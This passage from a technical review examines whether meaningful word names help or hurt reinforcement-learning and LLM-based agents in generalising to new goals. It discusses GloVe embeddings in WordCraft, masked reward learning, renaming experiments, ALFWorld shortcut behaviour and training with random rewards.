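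On simulated tasks with 10 to 50 demonstrations, the method consistently did better than imitation from the full image. It also held up better when objects had new textures or an extra distractor was present. Providing the selected features as a language embedding worked less well than providing the masked image. But the simulator supplied perfect outlines and names for the objects, which made the task easier than it would be for most real robots.

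A language model can also select the wrong features. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of handling this in a task where a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The program learned a reward function from demonstrations to predict which movements a person would prefer. It described each state with 19 numbers, and GPT-4o marked the relevant ones.

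The stricter approach sets all the other numbers to zero. The softer one keeps them but adds a penalty to the training error:

penalty = λ · Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · | r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s) |

Here mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 otherwise, r is the predicted reward, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state after random noise has changed number j. The program is penalized whenever an irrelevant number affects its prediction, but it can still use that number if the demonstrations strongly support doing so.

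With perfect masks, both approaches beat a program that received the instruction but no mask. The soft approach remained reliable with GPT-4o's masks, but the strict one did poorly. The program without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the soft approach.

Applying this directly to GloVe would be difficult. Each of the robot's 19 numbers represents a known property, such as the height of the table, but a single number in a GloVe vector has no clear meaning. A researcher would first have to find a direction in the embedding space for a property such as "kitchen", then penalise the agent for changing its picks when a word moves along that direction. Choosing the properties would also be hard, because the ones that matter in WordCraft can change from goal to goal.

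*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) searches for useful abstractions by trying them out. In a household game, it learns one for each family of tasks from 12 training examples and tests it on 19 to 47 others. The agent is a language model whose weights stay fixed, so the experiment tests how well the method finds an abstraction from few tasks. It doesn't test whether training makes a policy misuse its word vectors.

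### Sparse links between words and attributes

Spilsbury and Ilin (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, tried to stop an agent from learning unnecessary connections. Their agent moves around a grid of 64 squares and follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". Three types of object and six colours give 18 combinations. They held back six of these, so the agent might train on red keys and blue balls but not red balls.

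The agent compares the words with an object's colour and type separately, then multiplies the results:

S = Πₐ σ( α · Σ_w (c_a · g_w) + β )

Here c_a is the vector for one attribute, g_w is the vector for a word, and σ converts each result to a number between 0 and 1. An object gets a high score only if its colour and type both match. Training also penalises the links between words and attributes in proportion to their total absolute strength. A link remains only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty, so weak accidental links tend to disappear.

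The table shows how accurately different networks found the target, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Network | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM, in which the instruction rescales image features | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Transformer | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Sparse links only | 0.974 | 0.069 |
| Separate attributes only | 0.891 | 0.739 |
| Both | 0.951 | 0.951 |

The sparsity penalty barely helped with new combinations of attributes unless the network also treated the attributes separately. With both, the agent performed equally well on familiar and new combinations. Without the penalty, some networks linked the word "box" to the colour blue.

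With only 50 demonstrations per goal, the full agent did about as well as the other networks did on familiar goals with 2,500. But it was trained by imitation and learned its word vectors from scratch. It also received colour and type as separate inputs, whereas GloVe mixes all of a word's properties together. The test also used familiar words in new combinations, so it doesn't show what the agent would do with a new word.

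### Would simpler vectors or smaller weights help?

Sparsity could even make the WordCraft problem worse. In the earlier example where the accidental feature was twice as large as the useful one, ordinary training gave a new word a score of −0.6 instead of 1. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights favours using only the larger feature, because that feature needs a smaller weight. The new word's score would then fall to −1.

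Spilsbury and Ilin avoided this problem because their training data contained objects in several colours. The word "box" therefore appeared with boxes much more consistently than with the colour blue, and the penalty removed the link between "box" and blue. A penalty can't reliably remove an accidental link when it fits the training data as well as the correct one.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, doesn't solve the problem either. For the same two features, with sizes a and b, and a penalty of strength λ, the best weights are

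w = (a, b) / (a² + b² + λ)

A larger λ shrinks both weights by the same factor, so the agent still relies more on the accidental feature. Weight decay might help in a real network by limiting how much the network can memorise, but it wouldn't specifically remove prominent coincidences.

Höpner and colleagues' WordCraft agents were already regularised in another way, with a bonus for varied choices. If the 10% experiment used the same settings, GloVe finished last despite this bonus.

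Shorter vectors are a more promising option. With 50 numbers per word instead of 300, at most 50 goal vectors can be linearly independent, so the simplified policy could no longer treat each of 70 goals as a separate case and would have to use some patterns that several goals share. But shorter vectors may lose the difference between egg and milk while keeping their shared broad topic, and a coincidental pattern such as "kitchen" would come from that topic. Training WordCraft agents with GloVe vectors of several lengths, on both 70 and 560 goals, would show which effect is stronger.

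## Do agents built on large language models have the same problem?

Agents built on large language models can have a similar problem, because rewards on a narrow set of tasks can strengthen habits that fail elsewhere. But no published reinforcement learning experiment seems to test whether meaningful names help or hurt such an agent as the number of training goals shrinks.

### What does a language model change?

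GloVe gives "egg" the same vector in every context. A language model computes a word's vector from the text around it, so "egg" can get one vector in a task about pasta and another in a task about birds. An agent that uses GloVe has to use rewards to learn when egg and milk differ, while a language model may already have learned this from pages about cooking in its training text.

A language model can also choose actions without any new network. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, scored each command by the probability that the model would continue a description of the task with the words of that command:

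P(command) = P(w₁ | prompt) · P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) · …

They then rescaled the results so the probabilities of all available commands added up to 1. An agent like this starts with a policy that reflects both the facts and the patterns of action in its training text. For example, when the task was to walk to an object, their model gave most of the probability to movement commands before receiving any reward.

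This early knowledge isn't always enough to succeed. Carta and colleagues' model, the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5, completed 11% of its tasks before training, while random actions completed 15%. Newer models perform better at the start. The GPT-4o-mini agent that Sarukkai and colleagues tested in WordCraft succeeded on more than half of its tasks with only four human-written examples.

### Rewards can still strengthen the wrong habit

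Suppose a model has to find food in a kitchen, and in every training task the food is in the fridge. At first, the model goes straight to the fridge in 30% of attempts. In 10%, it reads the description of the room and goes wherever the food is, and in the other 60% it fails. The first two habits both earn a reward of 1. If each habit i has a score z_i, which softmax turns into a probability π_i, basic reinforcement learning changes the score on average by

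change in z_i ∝ π_i (r_i − r̄)

where r_i is the reward for that habit and r̄ is the average reward over all attempts. The score for going straight to the fridge rises three times as fast at first, simply because the model does it three times as often. By the time failures have dropped to 1%, the model goes straight to the fridge in 95% of attempts and reads the description in only 4%.

Many training programs penalise the policy for moving away from the original model. In this example, this penalty would keep the ratio between the two habits at three to one, so the model would still skip the description about 75% of the time. It would perform almost perfectly in training and then often fail when the food was on the table.

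A better prior would solve this problem. If the model had started out reading the description in 30% of attempts and going straight to the fridge in 10%, the same training would have taught it to read the description. Both habits earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on what the model tended to do before training.

### Natural and scrambled words

Li, Puig and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, compared meaningful and meaningless words at six training set sizes. Their agent used the language model GPT-2 to do chores in a simulated home called VirtualHome, such as putting two apples in the fridge. It learned by imitating demonstrations from a planning program, without rewards. Li and colleagues gave it the text in three forms:

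- **Natural:** ordinary English.
- **Scrambled:** a fixed shuffle of the whole vocabulary replaced each word with an unrelated one, so a goal about a fork and a table became "brought wise character trees fine yet".
- **Numbered:** each word became a number, whose vector the agent had to learn from scratch.

The scrambled version is much like shuffling GloVe vectors among the words, and the numbered version resembles random embeddings that training can change.

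The test tasks combined familiar things in new ways. For example, plates and fridges both appeared in training goals, but the agent never had to put a plate in a fridge until the test. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the agent completed.

| Demonstrations | Natural | Scrambled | Numbered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 500 | 22.2 | 18.6 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 | 26.8 | 27.0 | 18.8 |
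| 5,000 | 46.0 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| 10,000 | 58.2 | 55.8 | 54.6 |
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 57.8 |

Natural words gave a small advantage with 100 or 500 demonstrations and almost none with 20,000. One would expect the opposite if accurate word meanings were most harmful when data is scarce. But the test used no new words, so it doesn't show whether meaning would help or mislead the agent when it encounters them. Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations rather than the number of distinct goals.

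Much of the benefit of pretraining did not come from the meanings of individual words. When Li and colleagues trained the same network from random weights, its success on new combinations fell from 58.2% to 47.0%, a much larger drop than scrambling the words caused. Freezing the pretrained weights lowered it to 17.0%. In text games, however, frozen ALBERT and RoBERTa encoders usually did better than fine-tuned ones, perhaps because imitation provides steadier targets for fine-tuning than rewards do.

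Li and colleagues' agent solved none of the VirtualHome tasks when they trained it directly with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. After the agent had first learned from its own partial successes, PPO raised its success rate from 46.7% to 53.7% on familiar kinds of task and from 25.5% to 27.8% on new combinations, though the second increase is within the margin of error.

### New names after training with rewards

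Carta and colleagues did train a language model with rewards and then change the names. Their game, BabyAI-Text, describes a room in words, such as "You see a green ball 3 steps forward". The agent can turn, move, pick things up, drop them and use them. Its tasks include going to an object and putting one object next to another. After 1.5 million steps of PPO, the agent played altered versions of the game:

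| Change to the game | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Goals use familiar objects that were never goals in training | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| New real nouns, such as "tree" | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Invented names, such as "faze dax" | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Synonyms for the commands, such as "move ahead" for "go forward" | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The second row shows a test on unseen goals, which the agent passed easily. However, Carta and colleagues trained the agent on 19 of the 24 combinations of colour and object (79%), and didn't try training it on only a tenth of them.

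Invented names made almost no difference in this table, although Carta and colleagues mention a 13% fall in their text. In another experiment, with an agent trained only to go to objects, invented names lowered the success rate from 0.82 to 0.74. The agent still did well, which makes sense because it only had to find the name from its instructions in the description of the room, and didn't need to know what a ball is. In WordCraft, an agent can't work out what "faze dax" combines with by matching names.

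Replacing the commands with synonyms, however, cut success to 0.12, about the same as acting at random. Training had used the same few commands throughout, and Carta and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Pretraining gives a language model good information about what "move ahead" means, so this failure shows that an agent can fail to use such information after training on a narrow vocabulary.

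Carta and colleagues also trained an agent in a game where "turn left" made it turn right and vice versa. It did worse at first but then learned about as quickly as in the normal game. Rewards can therefore correct a misleading prior if the training tasks keep exposing the mistake, as nearly every task does with a wrong turn. An accidental link between kitchen words and reward may go uncorrected because the training tasks may never contradict it.

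In another of their experiments, a network with Flan-T5's word embeddings and random weights everywhere else learned no faster than one with entirely random weights. This suggests that the agent's success came mainly from the pretrained layers that combine the words, rather than from the word embeddings. These results come from only two training runs per agent, but the difference from the fully pretrained model was very large.

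### Newer models can see through new names

More recent renaming tests rarely involve agents trained with rewards. One exception is *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to train a language model to plan and tested it on Mystery BlocksWorld. Mystery BlocksWorld has the same rules as the well-known block-stacking puzzle BlocksWorld, but its names give no hint of what the actions do. The paper reports a large gain on this test, which suggests that the trained skill didn't depend entirely on familiar names. The result doesn't show whether training with meaningless names would have worked better or worse.

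Other studies change the names in a task for models that were not trained on it. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 20 planning problems with their standard names and none with obscure ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only slightly fewer problems with obscure names, though it used many more words of reasoning. It often recognised the original problem from its structure, as it did with the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban after every name had been changed.

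Some models can translate the names back. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that o4-mini solved 60% of the problems in one renamed task, and 98% when it first translated the names into familiar ones. In the blocks puzzle, the same step raised its success from 40% to 64%. Renaming may therefore hide a strong model's prior knowledge without removing it, which would make renaming a weaker control than shuffling GloVe vectors.

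An agent may also do worse with invented names for reasons other than the loss of meaning. In *Lomekwi* (2026), a game about discovering tools, pronounceable nonsense such as "varmkey" led a model to hallucinate a fantasy game that included a "wardbane". Models had trouble keeping track of random strings, and single letters worked best.

Meaningful names may sometimes mislead language models. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) compared two methods that use a language model to work out the rules of a game. Replacing the original names with abstract labels lowered one method's rewards but raised the other's in some games. The paper suggests that the original names may have encouraged wrong guesses, or that the improvement may be noise.

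None of these studies compares meaningful and meaningless names at several training set sizes. Li and colleagues made that comparison with imitation learning, and nobody seems to have repeated it with reinforcement learning.

### Unseen games can reward old habits

An agent can score high on unseen games and still have overfit, because those games may share the regularities of the training set. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, showed this clearly in ALFWorld, a popular set of household text games. They wrote a short script that solved all 134 unseen games by searching for each object in the places where it was most often found in the training games. At each stop, the script checks only whether the object is there. Once it has the object, it follows a fixed routine for the type of task.

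Chen and Chen then tested language models trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning. The best, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, solved 91.8% of the unseen games. It still solved 74.6% when they deleted every description of what the agent saw.

In that test, the agent could still see a list of permitted actions, which included "take bowl" only when there was a bowl to take. When Chen and Chen also added false "take" actions to the list, success fell to 23.9%. So the agent did use information from the game, but it could do well with very little of it.

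It also paid little attention to whether its actions worked. In one test, 30% of its attempts to handle objects failed without changing anything. It immediately retried the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases, though it often discovered the problem later. Such failures don't occur in normal training, so training did little to reward checking.

These habits resemble going straight to the fridge in the kitchen example. They help in ALFWorld because bowls are in similar places in the training and test games. The experiment doesn't show how much of the search order came from pretraining and how much from rewards. To find out, researchers could move the objects to unusual places and compare the agent before and after training.

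### Which training tasks preserve other skills?

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied a broader kind of generalisation. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on one of four environments at a time and tested it on the other three. The environments were ALFWorld, an online shop called WebShop, a simulated laboratory called SciWorld, and Sokoban. The model had already been trained on examples from all of them except Sokoban.

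Success rates rose in the environment used for training and fell in every other one. The table shows these changes in percentage points, along with two properties of each training environment that Liu and colleagues thought might explain them.

| Trained on | Change there | Average change in the other three | Characters per state | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
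| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents best keep their other skills when the training environment gives them a lot of information and requires long plans. Realism seems to matter less, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, preserved those skills better than training on the household tasks of ALFWorld. But four environments are too few to establish a pattern, and the one with the largest gain also caused the largest losses elsewhere. Longer training on Sokoban partly answers this objection, because it raised the gain there to 68.4 points while the average loss elsewhere was still only 4.7.

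Liu and colleagues also tested one of the two properties directly by adding irrelevant text to the states in half of the training attempts. For example, an ALFWorld state might mention that a wall is blue. Across two versions of the starting model, this improved success in 11 of 15 tests on other environments, left one unchanged and lowered three. The largest improvements were nearly ten percentage points. Irrelevant details that keep changing may keep an agent from relying on the exact look of its training tasks.

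Step-by-step reasoning seemed to help too. After training on ALFWorld, the model succeeded on 30.5% of WebShop tasks if it reasoned before acting and on 1.0% if it didn't. In the second case, the model didn't reason in training or in testing, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning during training prevented overfitting.

Some of the losses in other environments may come from forgetting, because training changes the weights that hold the model's earlier skills. This can't happen to frozen GloVe vectors.

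### Language models in WordCraft

Sarukkai and colleagues' WordCraft experiment is closer to the original question. They used 4,000 training tasks and 500 test tasks, and no goal appeared in both sets. Each task needed one or two combinations, and the agent could attempt four.

Their main method doesn't change the model's weights. The agent stores its successful attempts, and at each decision a program adds the ten most relevant ones to the prompt. Relevance depends on the similarity of text embeddings, so an agent that has to make a helicopter might see how it once made an airplane. The method relies on the same assumption as GloVe, that lessons about one thing apply to things with similar descriptions.

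This raised success on new goals from 55% to 64%. Some stored successes were bad examples, so Sarukkai and colleagues also scored each one by how often the agent succeeded after seeing it. Choosing the best example for each training task brought success to 72%, about the same as letting the original agent try each task five times and counting its best result. Fine-tuning the model on its successes worked slightly better, at 74%.

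The experiment had plenty of training data, though. The game has only about 700 things to make, so many goals must have appeared several times among the 4,000 tasks. Sarukkai and colleagues found that success generally rose as the agent attempted more training tasks, but they didn't limit the agent to a tenth of the goals or scramble the names.

### How much did the rewards teach?

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that a language model can improve during reinforcement learning without learning the new skill from the rewards. They trained two versions of OLMo-2 on arithmetic problems and assigned the rewards at random, so the rewards did not depend on whether the answers were right.

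One version came from the end of the model's main pretraining, and the other had been trained on a further 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) from a more carefully chosen mix of texts. Each version produced a set of answers, and Mao and colleagues trained both versions on each set with identical rewards. They repeated every combination 16 times.

| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before training | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
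|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the difference must come from what it had learned beforehand. The average gains were modest, but in the best run accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Random rewards can apparently bring out an ability that the model already has but rarely uses.

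Arithmetic is very different from acting in a game, so these numbers don't measure how much pretraining contributed to the agents above. In Carta and colleagues' game with left and right swapped, for instance, the agent must have learned something from the rewards, because its prior knowledge was misleading. But a test comparing meaningful and scrambled names should include agents trained with random rewards. If the agent with meaningful names improved just as much under random rewards, its advantage would come from pretraining rather than from anything it had learned from the training goals.
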